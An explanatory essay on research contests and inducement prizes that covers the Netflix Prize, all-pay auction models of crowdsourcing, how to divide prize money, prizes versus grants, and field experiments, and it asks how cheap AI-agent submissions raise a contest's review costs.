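# Contests as a way to reward crowdsourced and open research, and what cheap submissions do to them

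## What a research contest is and how economists model it

In a research contest, an organiser poses a problem, promises prize money in advance and pays it according to how the solutions rank. In one of the best known, the Netflix Prize, the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million in October 2006 for a program that could predict its customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Almost three years later, it paid the whole sum to a team of seven. Netflix said when it announced the award that more than 40,000 teams from 186 countries had sent in work. It had also paid two interim prizes of $50,000 each, but the other teams received nothing.

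Under its contest rules, Netflix (2006) gave contestants about 100 million ratings, each from one to five stars, and asked them to predict 2.8 million more that it withheld. It scored the predictions by a single number, their root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between the predicted and actual ratings. Cinematch, Netflix's own system, had an error of 0.9525, and a team needed 0.8572 or lower to qualify. A public leaderboard, updated as new scores came in, showed each team's error on half of the withheld ratings. Netflix kept the scores on the other half secret and used them to decide the prize. Once a team appeared to have qualified, all teams had thirty more days to submit. The winner then had to license the method to Netflix, publish a description of it and convince a panel of judges that the code could have produced the predictions.

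On 26 July 2009, a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted predictions with an error of 0.8567. Twenty minutes later a rival team, The Ensemble, submitted predictions with the same error. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that the two errors differed only in the fifth decimal place, and Netflix rounded to four. Under the rules a tie went to the earlier submission, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the entire $1 million prize.

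Some losing contestants did months of unpaid work. Joseph Sill, a former hedge-fund analyst, spent most of a year on the problem without a salary, and his team lost after being in first place with one day to go (Sill 2010, *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*). Even the team that won the first $50,000 interim prize earned less than $25 an hour. It reported more than 2,000 hours of work, according to Amatriain (2013), *Big & Personal*, an account from inside Netflix.

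It is harder to judge what Netflix got for its money. Amatriain writes that the company put into service two of the 107 algorithms in that first interim solution. Engineers also tested parts of the final winning solution and concluded that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of deploying it. Prediction error was a stand-in for the quality of recommendations, which is much harder to score, and by 2009 the company had shifted its focus away from predicting ratings.

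### Paying by rank

Most research is paid for in other ways. An employer pays a wage for time, whatever the result, and a funder pays a grant before the work starts, based on a proposal. A client pays a contractor once the work meets agreed terms. In a contest, pay depends on how a piece of work compares with other people's, and contestants who rank too low receive nothing for their effort.

The modern theory of paying people by rank begins with Lazear and Rosen (1981), who were trying to explain executive pay in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. They argue that if an employer can easily observe effort, a wage for effort is best because it spares workers the risk of bad luck. If effort is hard to observe but output is easy to measure, as it is for sales staff, the employer can pay for each unit of output. Paying by rank becomes attractive when it is easier to tell which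 of two people did better than to measure how well each did.

In Lazear and Rosen's model, two workers compete for a large prize and a smaller one, both fixed beforehand. The margin of victory doesn't affect pay, so the gap between the prizes drives effort. They prove that for workers who do not mind risk, the right pair of prizes leads to the same effort as paying each worker the full value of their output, even though two equally good workers end up with very different pay.

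Ranking has another advantage when chance affects all contestants in the same way. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* analyses risk-averse workers whose output depends partly on a shock common to all of them. The best tournament outperforms the best set of separate contracts if that shock varies enough, while the contracts do better if there is no common shock. The difficulty of an unsolved problem is plausibly a shock of this kind. Netflix wrote in its rules that a 10% improvement might take months or years, and under a contract with a fixed target, each researcher would have borne that uncertainty.

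Ordinary contracts are especially weak for research because, as Taylor (1995) points out in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, a sponsor often cannot observe research effort and a court cannot verify the value of the results. A fixed prize avoids both problems, since nobody has to monitor the work and a court need only establish that the sponsor paid the promised sum. In Taylor's model, contestants pay for random draws from a range of possible innovations and submit their best, and only the winner receives anything.

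Research contests are much older than the theory of them. In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held the Rainhill Trials to choose a locomotive, and George and Robert Stephenson won £500 with the Rocket (Fullerton, Linster and colleagues, 1999, *Acquisition Reform*).

Crowdsourcing websites, where anyone can post a task and a reward to a large community, gave economists a new reason to study contests. DiPalantino and Vojnovic (2009), in *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions*, model such a site as a set of all-pay auctions that users choose among. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays their bid, but only the highest bidder gets the item. In a contest, the work is the bid and the prize is the item, and losers can't get their work back.

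### The all-pay model

Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011), in *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*, set out a simple version of the model. There are n contestants and a prize worth 1. Each contestant has a skill v, which only they know, though everyone knows how skill varies across the population. A contestant who puts in effort e produces a submission of quality

q = v × e.

Skill is therefore a rate of work, and the same quality costs a skilled contestant less effort. The units of effort are shares of the prize, so that in a $100,000 contest an effort of 0.25 costs $25,000. The best submission takes everything, a winner-take-all rule that, as Chawla and colleagues prove, gives a better top submission than any other fixed division of the prize. Since e = q/v, a contestant's expected payoff is

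(chance of winning) − q/v.

A contestant's chance of winning depends on what the other contestants do, and their best choices depend on everyone else's. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no contestant can gain by changing only their own. A strategy here is a rule b(v) that assigns a quality to each skill level v.

Suppose that skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that all the rivals follow the same rule b, under which more skill means better work. A contestant of skill v can produce any quality they like. If they produce b(z), the quality that the rule assigns to skill z, they beat every rival whose skill is below z. One rival falls below z with probability z, and all n − 1 of them do so with probability zⁿ⁻¹. The expected payoff is then

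zⁿ⁻¹ − b(z)/v.

Raising z a little changes this payoff at the rate (n − 1)zⁿ⁻² − b′(z)/v, where b′ is the slope of b. If the rule is an equilibrium, the contestant can do no better than to follow it, so the best choice of z must be their own skill v and the rate of change must be zero there. This gives

b′(v) = (n − 1)vⁿ⁻¹.

A contestant with no skill produces nothing, so b(0) = 0, and adding up the slope from 0 to v gives the equilibrium quality:

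b(v) = ((n − 1)/n) vⁿ.

Under this rule, the payoff rises with z until z reaches v and then falls, so following the rule is the best choice.

Chawla and colleagues derive the general formula by a shorter route. In equilibrium, a bidder in an all-pay auction bids what they would pay on average in an auction where only the winner pays and the price is the second-highest bid. A contestant of skill v wins with probability vⁿ⁻¹, and when they win, their strongest rival has an average skill of ((n − 1)/n)v. The product of the two is the contestant's average payment, which is again b(v).

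Dividing quality by skill gives the effort, ((n − 1)/n) vⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance of winning multiplied by (n − 1)/n. Each contestant therefore puts in effort worth half of their expected winnings when there are two contestants, and nine-tenths when there are ten. The table shows the results for three levels of skill.

| Skill | Chance of winning, n = 2 | Effort, n = 2 | Quality, n = 2 | Chance of winning, n = 10 | Effort, n = 10 | Quality, n = 10 |
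|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.405 | 39% | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A contestant of middling skill works fairly hard against one rival but barely tries against nine. To win the larger contest, they would need all nine rivals to be less skilled, which happens once in 512 contests. They spend the effort whether or not they win, so spending even 1% of the prize would lose them money on average. Only contestants with a skill above about 0.93 produce better work in a field of ten than in a field of two. They are more likely to face a close rival in the larger field, so they have to work harder to stay ahead.

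The model depends on contestants differing in skill and each knowing only their own. Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, study identical contestants who choose a quality at a known cost. If prizes differ by rank, no fixed choice of quality can be an equilibrium, because a rival could move up by producing something very slightly better. The contestants therefore have to randomise their quality.

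People generally respond to prizes as the theory suggests. *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* reports a randomised field experiment on Taskcn, a large Chinese crowdsourcing site, in which higher rewards brought more and better submissions. However, strong users tended to avoid tasks for which someone had already posted a good solution. The basic model cannot capture this sensible caution because its contestants choose without seeing one another's work.

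Laboratory evidence on Taylor's version supports a similar conclusion. Fullerton and colleagues had 103 students play it for money and found that average effort and the quality of the winning entries came close to the predictions. But some students spent far more than the theory implied, and others far less. The equilibrium seems to predict the behaviour of a whole field of contestants better than that of any one contestant.

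### An invented contest

The basic model also leaves out the work of judging. It assumes that each contestant submits one entry and that the organiser can identify the best one without spending time or money. Judging was nearly that easy for most of the Netflix Prize, since a server could compute the error of any set of predictions. But according to Netflix, the submissions were so sophisticated that the judges needed several weeks to check the winner.

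An invented contest can illustrate such costs. An organiser has $100,000 for prizes, and 20 contestants compete to solve a research problem. An attempt is one try at the problem, whether or not the contestant sends it in. Each attempt costs the contestant $1,000 by hand, or $10 with an AI agent, a program that works through the task largely on its own. A submission is an attempt that reaches the organiser for scoring. The organiser spends $50 reviewing each submission, on top of the prize money.

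Suppose first that everyone works by hand and the whole budget goes to the winner. Another attempt costs $1,000 and is worth making only if it raises the contestant's chance of winning by more than one percentage point, so contestants have good reason to drop weak ideas early. If each contestant makes and submits one attempt, together they spend $20,000 and the organiser spends $1,000 on review.

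Now suppose each contestant has an agent and the same $1,000, which pays for 100 attempts. Each attempt is worth making if it adds more than a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of winning. If the contestants submit every attempt, the organiser receives 2,000 submissions. The contestants still spend $20,000 in total, but reviewing the submissions now costs $100,000, as much as the prize.

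When contestants work by hand, an attempt costs twenty times as much as its review, and that expense deters them from submitting most hopeless work. A contestant using an AI agent can spend $10 on an attempt that costs the organiser $50 to review. What happens to a contest when an attempt costs less than its review?

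## Deciding whether to run a contest at all

Before considering review costs, an organiser has to decide whether a contest suits their purpose better than a grant or a contract, which depends largely on what they want from the work. An organiser who wants the single best result, such as the most accurate program for forecasting demand, will use only one submission. If the task is to transcribe an archive, with each contestant taking different pages, the organiser benefits from everyone's work and wants as much of it as possible.

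Sometimes an organiser needs submissions to meet a certain standard and gains little from quality beyond it. *Contest Design with Threshold Objectives* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2021) gives the example of a survey, in which many adequate responses can be more useful than a few perfect ones. An organiser may also want a range of approaches to compare or combine. A contest to analyse immune-system data produced 89 new computational approaches, some better than the methods in use at the US National Institutes of Health and Harvard Medical School. This example comes from *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, a literature review by Challenge Works, a British organisation that runs prize competitions.

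The best prize rule depends on the organiser's aim. In the basic model, winner-take-all produces the best top submission. Elkind and colleagues prove that an organiser who wants as many contestants as possible to reach a target should instead split the money equally among a number of top-ranked contestants. The aim also determines how much of the contestants' work is wasted.

### The price of a contest

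Suppose first that the organiser offers a contract with a fixed payment of 1, and contractors bid for it by promising a level of quality. In the all-pay model, a person of skill v needs effort worth 1 to produce quality v, so they would lose money by promising more than v. The most skilled contractor wins by promising slightly more than the second most skilled could deliver, and only the winner does any work.

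Suppose the organiser offers the same payment as the prize in a winner-take-all contest. The revenue equivalence principle from auction theory implies that the contestants together produce, on average, the same total quality as the contractor would have alone. But that quality is spread over n submissions, and an organiser who wants only the best one has to throw the rest away.

Chawla and colleagues prove that, on average, the best submission carries at least half of the total. People who are likely to lose put in little effort, so there is a limit to how much work can go to waste. To see why the limit is a half, let t be the share of the population less skilled than a given contestant. That contestant beats all n − 1 rivals with probability tⁿ⁻¹. Their equilibrium quality is this probability multiplied by g(t), the quality they would have had to promise, on average, when winning the contract.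 Their submission turns out to be the best with probability tⁿ⁻¹ and is otherwise wasted. Across all n contestants, the expected gap between used and wasted quality is therefore

n ∫₀¹ g(t) tⁿ⁻¹ (2tⁿ⁻¹ − 1) dt.

The bracket is negative for contestants who would lose more often than they win, and positive for the most skilled. If g(t) were 1 for everyone, the whole expression would equal 1/(2n − 1), which is positive. Because g(t) actually rises with skill, the positive part gets more weight, so used quality is greater than wasted quality for any number of contestants.

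When skills are evenly spread, as in the earlier example, a contestant with skill v submits work of quality ((n − 1)/n)vⁿ. The average of vⁿ over the population is 1/(n + 1), so n contestants produce an expected total quality of (n − 1)/(n + 1). The most skilled contestant submits the best work. For that contestant the average of vⁿ is 1/2, so the best submission has an expected quality of (n − 1)/(2n), which is (n + 1)/(2n) of the expected total.

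| Contestants | Expected total (also the quality from a contract) | Expected best submission | Best as a share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.495 | 50.5% |

With two contestants, the best submission accounts for three-quarters of the total quality. As more contestants enter, its share falls towards a half, so an organiser who could have used a contract gets little more than half the quality it would have bought for the same money.

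The simple auction is not always the best form of procurement, however. An organiser can sometimes get more by refusing bids below a minimum standard. Auction theorists have shown that no other auction does better than this if the distribution of skill is "regular", which means that the quantity

v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

never falls as v rises. Here F(v) is the share of people whose skill is below v, and f(v) is the density of people at v. The first term is the quality that someone of skill v could deliver. The second is a deduction, because giving people at that level a better chance of winning lets everyone more skilled get away with less work. For skills spread evenly between 0 and 1, the quantity is 2v − 1, which always rises, so the distribution is regular. Normal and exponential distributions are regular too.

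The quantity may not always rise with skill in a field that mixes two groups. Chawla and colleagues consider a field where three-quarters of the people have skills spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the rest have skills between 2 and 3. The quantity rises to 1.67 just below a skill of 2, then drops to 1 just above it, where there are fewer people.

If the distribution of skill is regular, a contest with a suitable minimum standard, such as Netflix's 10% improvement, is within a factor of 2 of the best conventional procurement. For other distributions, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 4, because an auction with a minimum standard may itself achieve only half of what the best procurement would. Choosing the right minimum requires knowing how skill varies, but if the distribution is regular, a contest with n contestants and no minimum is still within a factor of 2n/(n − 1), or about 2.1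 for 20 contestants.

For research, this comparison probably overstates the case for contracts. It assumes that contractors know what they can deliver and that the organiser can hold them to it, despite the difficulties with research contracts that Taylor described. On the other hand, it leaves out the work of reviewing n submissions instead of one. The loss also depends on the aim, because an organiser who can use every submission gets the same total quality from a contest as from a contract.

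### Whether prizes lead to research

The most famous inducement prize, meaning one promised in advance for reaching a stated goal, dates from 1714, when the British government offered £20,000 (about £4 million today) for a way to determine a ship's longitude at sea. LSE's *Innovation by design* credits the offer with producing a solution whose principles are still in use. But historical successes can mislead. The economic historian Zorina Khan examined prize-giving institutions of the 18th and 19th centuries and found that they never awarded most of the prizes they offered. Their judging was often inconsistent, and most of the organisations that specialised in prizes for industry eventually became disillusioned with prizes.

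The best evidence in favour of prizes comes from the annual competitions for farm technology that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) matched about 15,000 entries to patent records. Doubling the number of awards brought in a third more entrants, and the prizes also had a positive effect on patents. Medals had more effect than money. The society chose some of its prize categories by strict rotation, so it could not simply have been picking fields that were already flourishing. Inventors moving over from other work did not explain the increase either.

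Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) reviewed the literature for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* and found no other study that tried to establish a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation itself. They trust at least the direction of the result, but doubt that we can learn much about modern prizes for other technologies from Victorian farm machinery.

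They give several reasons for the gap. Economists have mostly modelled prizes as a substitute for patents, but modern winners can usually have both, so the theory offers little to test. Researchers have relied on case histories and haven't estimated what would have happened without the prize. Prizes also vary so much that findings about one kind may not apply to another. The evidence is somewhat stronger for recognition prizes, such as the Nobel, which reward work already done. In the five to ten years after such a prize, the winning topic attracted about 40% more publications than similar topics.

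The driverless car shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from a single success. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held races for autonomous vehicles in 2004, 2005 and 2007, and leaders of the winning teams later ran Google's driverless-car project. Challenge Works' *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026) credits the races with creating the industry. They may have done so, but nobody knows how soon it would have appeared without them. Sigurdson (2021) did measure one effect. Over the ten years after the 2005 race, scientists who took part had 31% more distinct co-authors a year than similar scientists who did not. Kudymowa and colleagues note that it is unclear how far wider collaboration leads to more or better innovation.

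Prizes can attract other people's money. Teams spent more than $100 million pursuing the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private crewed spaceflight. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that a large prize typically attracts spending of two to ten times its value, although they did not check the underlying figures and suspect that researchers study successful prizes more often. In the all-pay model, contestants' total spending does not exceed the prize on average, because anyone who expected to lose money would stay out. The Ansari teams must therefore have wanted something besides the prize, such as publicity or a future business, and the winner soon secured a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic. An organiser with an obscure problem in pure mathematics cannot count on such investment.

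Organisations that run prizes argue confidently for them in 2026, despite the gaps in the evidence. They say an organiser can set an ambitious goal, leave the method open and pay only if somebody succeeds, without having to predict who will. NIH gives much the same reasons, and adds that prizes reach people who would not normally take part in its research. CSET's *Prize Competitions and the Genesis Mission*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts 607 US federal prize competitions between 2020 and 2025 and describes failure as rare. But a competition can award its prize and still produce only work that someone would have done anyway. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Prize Competitions*, reports limited information on whether federal prizes spur innovation. Challenge Works has an obvious interest in promoting prizes, yet it too acknowledges the lack of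 robust evidence and recommends prizes as a complement to grants.

Running a contest costs money even if nobody wins, so the claim that organisers pay only for results also needs qualifying. *Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024) gives a budget for L2RPN, a four-month contest on operating electricity grids that had 300 participants. Design and scientific expertise cost €170,000, engineering €120,000 and data €70,000. Prizes, travel and a conference came to about €30,000, or 8% of the total.

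### The case for grants

A prize arrives after the work is finished, so contestants have to pay for the work themselves or find investors. Suppose a serious submission to the invented $100,000 contest takes three months and a contestant gives up $15,000 in wages to write it. With a one-in-four chance of winning, they gain $10,000 on average after subtracting the lost wages, but three times out of four they lose $15,000. A company or university can spread such losses over many contests, but someone with rent to pay and no savings can't afford to enter, however good their chances.

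A grant pays for work as it is done, and the funder bears the risk of failure. A prize shifts that risk to participants, which CSET counts as an advantage. But the outsiders whom organisers hope to attract are often the least able to bear it. A prize may therefore allow more people to compete even though fewer can afford to.

Some organisers respond by paying contestants along the way. The modern Longitude Prize, which opened in 2014, offered £8 million for a rapid test to show whether a patient had a bacterial infection, and promising teams received seed funding before a winner emerged in 2024. *A ‘British Nobel Prize’*, a proposal from the British innovation foundation Nesta, would go further. In its example of a £10 million prize, ten teams receive £300,000 each at the start, five of them get another £800,000 each after a year, and the winner gets the last £3 million. Teams would receive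 70% of the money before the final award. This would help people who can't fund themselves, but judges would have to pick the first ten teams on promise alone, which is also a difficulty with grants.

Grants are also better suited to work that nobody can score. Prizes require a goal that the organiser can define in advance, so they are a poor fit for basic research and unexpected discoveries. Even in engineering, the rules may capture only part of what matters. The Progressive Automotive X Prize offered $10 million for an energy-efficient car, but fuel economy was much easier to measure than whether people would want to buy the car. Galasso, Mitchell and Virag (2018) show in a model that contestants paid only for the measurable part have good reason to neglect the rest. Grants don't make the rest easier to measure, but they don't reward researchers for neglecting it.

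A funder who awards several grants can also ask each team to try a different approach and share what it learns. Contestants racing for a prize may duplicate one another's work and keep useful findings secret. Wright (1983), as summarised by Challenge Works, compares patents, prizes and research contracts and finds that such races can consume more resources than the solution is worth. In his model, contracts and grants are best for predictable work with a high chance of success. When research costs are uncertain, prizes and patents both do better than contracts, and prizes suit problems that are difficult but not wildly speculative. A prize is preferable to a patent only if the funder is well informed about both the cost of the research and the value of the solution.

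### When a contest is the better choice

A contest makes most sense when the organiser can recognise a solution but cannot tell who will find it. Recognising it requires a test that contestants accept as fair and that measures what the organiser wants. The Longitude Prize on infections had such a test, since judges could check whether a device distinguished bacterial infections quickly and accurately. A prize for the most important new idea in medicine would depend on the judges' taste, and contestants would have to guess what the judges would favour before doing months of work.

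Uncertainty about who can succeed justifies the waste in a contest. If only two laboratories could plausibly solve a problem, the organiser can negotiate with both, and paying one directly may well be cheaper than having both do the whole job. An open call is more useful when the organiser can't tell who might solve the problem. Lakhani and colleagues looked at 166 scientific problems that companies had posted online after their own laboratories had failed to solve them. Outsiders solved about 30%, and those whose expertise lay far from the problem's field were more likely to succeed. A search among the usual experts or a grant committee that relied on track records would probably have missed them.

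Finally, reviewing a submission should cost much less than producing one. A contract leaves the organiser with one piece of work to check, whereas a contest with 20 contestants leaves at least 20. If each submission were a long argument that cost $2,000 in expert time to assess, reviewing 20 would add $40,000 to the $100,000 prize. Review can still be expensive if producing a submission costs far more. The Longitude Prize judges required extensive trials in doctors' surgeries, but few teams would get that far without years of development. The invented contest easily meets this condition when people work by hand, but not when they use AI agents.

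## Setting and dividing the prize money

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how best to split £100 between a first and a second prize, and recommended a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2000) point out in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* that Galton never said what the organiser wanted from the contest, so his answer was somewhat arbitrary.

Moldovanu and Sela assume that the organiser wants the highest total quality across all submissions, and that each contestant knows only their own skill. The best division of the prize money then depends on how quickly effort rises with quality. If work that is twice as good takes twice the effort (linear) or less (concave), the whole budget should go to the winner, however skill varies across the field. If it takes more than twice the effort (convex), two or more prizes may do better.

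The all-pay model described earlier has linear costs, so a single prize is best for both total quality and the quality of the top submission. Chawla and colleagues contrast this winner-take-all approach with that of TopCoder, a programming contest site that gave two-thirds of the money to the best submission and one-third to the second best.

### TopCoder's split with three contestants

Suppose that three contestants compete for a budget of 1, with skills spread evenly between 0 and 1. With b(v) again the equilibrium quality at skill v, a contestant who produces b(z) comes first if both rivals have skills below z, which happens with probability z². They come second if exactly one rival does, which has probability 2z(1 − z). Under TopCoder's split, their expected prize is

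(2/3)z² + (1/3) × 2z(1 − z) = (2/3)z.

Their expected payoff is (2/3)z − b(z)/v. In equilibrium the best choice of z is the contestant's own skill v, so b′(v) = (2/3)v and

b(v) = v²/3.

Under winner-take-all, the earlier formula gives b(v) = 2v³/3. The table compares the two rules for a budget of $100,000.

| Skill | Effort, one prize | Effort, split | Quality, one prize | Quality, split | Expected profit, one prize | Expected profit, split |
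|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $4,200 | $8,300 | 0.01 | 0.02 | $2,100 | $8,300 |
| 0.5 | $16,700 | $16,700 | 0.08 | 0.08 | $8,300 | $16,700 |
| 0.75 | $37,500 | $25,000 | 0.28 | 0.19 | $18,800 | $25,000 |
| 1.0 | $66,700 | $33,300 | 0.67 | 0.33 | $33,300 | $33,300 |

Contestants with skill below 1/2 work harder under the split, and those above that level work less. The organiser is worse off overall. The best submission comes from the most skilled of the three contestants, for whom v² averages 3/5 and v³ averages 1/2, so its expected quality falls from 1/3 under winner-take-all to 1/5 under the split. Expected total quality falls from 1/2 to 1/3. All but the very best contestants would still prefer the split, because it gives them a higher expected profit.

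The gaps between adjacent prizes explain this pattern. A contestant who improves slightly may overtake one of their two rivals. With probability v the other rival is weaker, so overtaking means moving from second place to first. With probability 1 − v the other rival is stronger, and overtaking means moving from third to second. The reward for a small improvement is therefore

2v × (first prize − second prize) + 2(1 − v) × (second prize − third prize).

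Skilled contestants respond mainly to the top gap, between first and second prize, and weak ones to the bottom gap, between second prize and nothing. Winner-take-all puts the whole budget into the top gap, while TopCoder's split makes each gap a third of the budget. Moving a dollar from first prize to second widens the bottom gap by one dollar but narrows the top gap by two. In this example, a dollar in either gap adds the same amount to total quality, so the move always lowers total quality.

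The split lowers quality less when there are more contestants. With 20, as in the invented contest, the expected quality of the best submission falls from 0.475 to 0.385, and the total falls only from 0.90 to 0.87. Everyone with a skill below 18/19 works harder under the split, and their extra work almost makes up for the reduced effort of the few people above that level.

An organiser who wants a better top submission may gain more by setting a minimum standard. With three contestants, Chawla and colleagues' formulas give an optimal minimum quality of 1/4, which raises the expected quality of the best submission from 0.333 to 0.375, but one time in four nobody will enter. With 20 contestants, the gain almost disappears.

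### When better work gets steadily harder

In most research, the last improvements probably take more effort than the first. Moldovanu and Sela illustrate this convexity with the $20 prize that the economist Avinash Dixit offers to the student who claps longest at the end of his game theory course. They report that pain is "a highly convex function of clapping duration" and recommend several prizes.

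The case for one large prize is weaker when costs are convex, meaning that each further improvement takes more effort than the last. The most skilled contestants are already at the point where further improvement takes a lot of effort, so if a smaller first prize makes them work less, quality falls only a little. The same money, spent on lower prizes, may bring much larger improvements from contestants who have barely started.

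To make this precise, let w be skill times effort, which was simply quality in the linear model. Quality is now g(w), and g flattens out as w grows. The prizes determine w exactly as before. Let A be the w that a contestant reaches when a single prize takes the whole budget, and let D be the rate at which w changes as money moves from first prize to second. Moldovanu and Sela prove that a second prize raises total quality if and only if

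the average of D × g′(A) over all contestants is positive.

Here g′(A) is the quality gained from a little more w. It is largest for contestants who are doing little, and D is positive for those same contestants.

In the three-contestant example, A is 2v³/3 and D is v² − 2v³. If w rises with the square of quality, so that doubling quality requires four times the effort, the average is still negative and one prize remains best. A second prize helps only when w rises faster than the cube of quality. Even then, it raises the total quality of the submissions but not the quality of the top one, for which a single prize remains best in this example however high the power.

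Moldovanu and Sela's three-contestant example also uses squared costs, but the best division there is about 63% for first place and 37% for second. A second prize helps more in this case because the weakest contestant needs only twice the effort of the strongest to produce the same work. In a field with skills down to zero, some people produce almost nothing even with a second prize to encourage them. Dividing the money this way in the example increases total quality by about 4% over winner-take-all, so an organiser who is unsure about the cost curve doesn't risk much by offering one prize.

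The risk can be much greater if contestants are equally good and know it. In the model of Golrezaei and colleagues, identical contestants randomise the quality of their entries, and if last place pays nothing, each spends on average exactly what they expect to win. Their combined spending therefore equals the whole prize budget on average, whatever the other prizes are. The division affects only how evenly they spread that spending.

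Suppose 20 identical contestants compete for $100,000. Under winner-take-all, a contestant spends less than a dollar half the time, and occasionally close to the full $100,000. If everyone except the last-placed contestant receives an equal prize of $5,263, most contestants spend nearly that amount. When cost rises in proportion to quality, both rules give the same average quality. When cost rises with the square of quality, average quality is 2.3 times as high under equal prizes, and about five times as high with 100 contestants. Golrezaei and colleagues prove that this ratio grows without limit as contestants are added. But with 20 contestants and squared costs, the best submission is about three times as good under winner-take-all, so whether the organiser wants a high average or one excellent submission matters far more here than in Moldovanu and Sela's example.

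Earlier work on identical contestants found one or the other of these two extremes best in particular cases. Golrezaei and colleagues show that, for a wide range of aims, the best division lies between them, with a top prize, equal prizes for all the middle ranks and nothing for last place. A scale that pays a little less at each rank does no better. However, that conclusion depends on contestants being identical. Where skills are private and costs are convex enough, Moldovanu and Sela find that the best scale may have a different prize for every rank but the last.

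### Reasons to divide the prize anyway

Organisers and weak contestants often know who the strong contestants are. *Effective Prize Structure for Simple Crowdsourcing Contests with Participation Costs* (Sarne and Lepioshkin, 2017) studies contestants who decide only whether to enter and cannot control the quality of their work. In one example, scaled to a budget of $100,000, a strong contestant's submission is worth up to $825,000 and a weak contestant's up to $575,000. Entering costs the strong contestant about $41,000 and the weak one $55,000. The weak contestant would win a single prize 35% of the time. That chance is worth $35,000, which is less than the cost of entering, so they stay out.

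With a first prize of $33,000 and a second prize of $67,000, both contestants enter, and the expected value of the best submission rises from about $412,000 to $479,000. Few organisers could use such a rule, because contestants with any control over their work would try to come second. Still, the example shows that an organiser who cares only about the best submission may want to pay for a second entrant. Sarne and Lepioshkin prove that the advantage comes entirely from the differences between contestants, since winner-take-all is best when they are alike. Sela and Tsahi reach a similar conclusion in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Best-of-Three All-Pay Auctions* for two players who compete over several rounds. If the players are equally strong, the way the money is divided has no effect on total effort, but if one is stronger, the organiser should set aside some of it for winners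 of the early rounds.

Contestants' dislike of risk is another reason to split the prize money. Suppose 20 equally good contestants compete for $100,000. A single prize gives each of them a 5% chance of $100,000, and ten equal prizes give each a 50% chance of $10,000. Both chances are worth $5,000 on average. But a contestant who has $20,000 in savings and values every doubling of their wealth equally would trade the chance at the single prize for a guaranteed $1,900 or so, and the chance at one of the ten prizes for about $4,500. Moldovanu and Sela conjecture that several prizes are best when contestants dislike risk enough, but they don't prove it, because equilibria with risk-averse contestants are hard to compute.

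A split can also attract people who would otherwise not enter. In the three-contestant example, suppose reading the rules and preparing the data costs $5,000 before any real work begins, and the other two contestants enter regardless. A newcomer then needs a skill of at least 0.39 to break even under winner-take-all, but only 0.15 under the split. These extra entrants are the least likely to win, so they are worth attracting mainly when the organiser wants wide participation or can't tell in advance who is good.

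Finally, some organisers can use more than one submission. Predictions from several algorithms are often more accurate when combined, especially if the algorithms make different mistakes. Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, in *Contests for Predictive Algorithms*, model an organiser who combines two algorithms of quality s₁ and s₂ into one of quality

s₁ + s₂ − λs₁s₂.

The number λ measures how far the algorithms overlap. If λ is negative, each algorithm makes the other more valuable, and the organiser should pay both contestants at the same rate for each unit of quality. If the overlap is moderate, the organiser should still pay both, but at a higher rate for the winner. If the algorithms are close substitutes, the organiser should pay only the winner. And if the contestants also enjoy the work enough to do it well without pay, the best prize may be zero.

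Suppose the runner-up's costs are three times the winner's and both work only for money. With no overlap, the best rate for each is 50 cents per dollar of value. With λ = 1, it is 45 cents for the winner and 27 cents for the runner-up. These rates pay for measured quality, and a contest with fixed prizes can only approximate them. To set them, the organiser must also know the overlap before the contest starts.

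### What happened in experiments

Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, compared a single prize with multiple prizes in a weekend contest held with the life-sciences company Thermo Fisher in Baja California, Mexico. Contestants had 54 hours to build software that would help small clinics and laboratories access expensive medical equipment. The 132 entrants were 93 individuals and 39 teams. After the entrants registered, the researchers randomly assigned half of them to compete for a single prize of $15,000, about 79% of a Mexican software developer's annual income. The other half competed for ten prizes with the same total, from $6,000 for first place to $600 each for fifth to tenth.

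Judges scored the submissions without knowing which group they came from.

| Result | One prize | Ten prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants who submitted | 33% | 30% |
| Overall quality (higher is better) | 2.78 | 2.43 |
| Novelty (higher is better) | 3.21 | 2.61 |

The differences in submission rates and overall quality could have been due to chance. The difference in novelty was statistically significant (p = 0.04), as the researchers had predicted. They argue that a single prize encourages contestants to risk unusual ideas, because a safe submission that comes fifth earns nothing. Only 42 entrants submitted anything, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the other four criteria, such as functionality and ease of use.

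Because people registered before they knew the prizes, this experiment could not show whether the way the money is divided affects who enters. In *The Creativity Contest*, Bol, LaViers and Sandvik told people the prizes first. They invited 941 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to suggest questions that would catch inattentive survey-takers. They offered half the workers one prize of $100 and the other half ten prizes of $10. They also varied whether the ideas were judged by fellow workers or by the researchers who commission such surveys.

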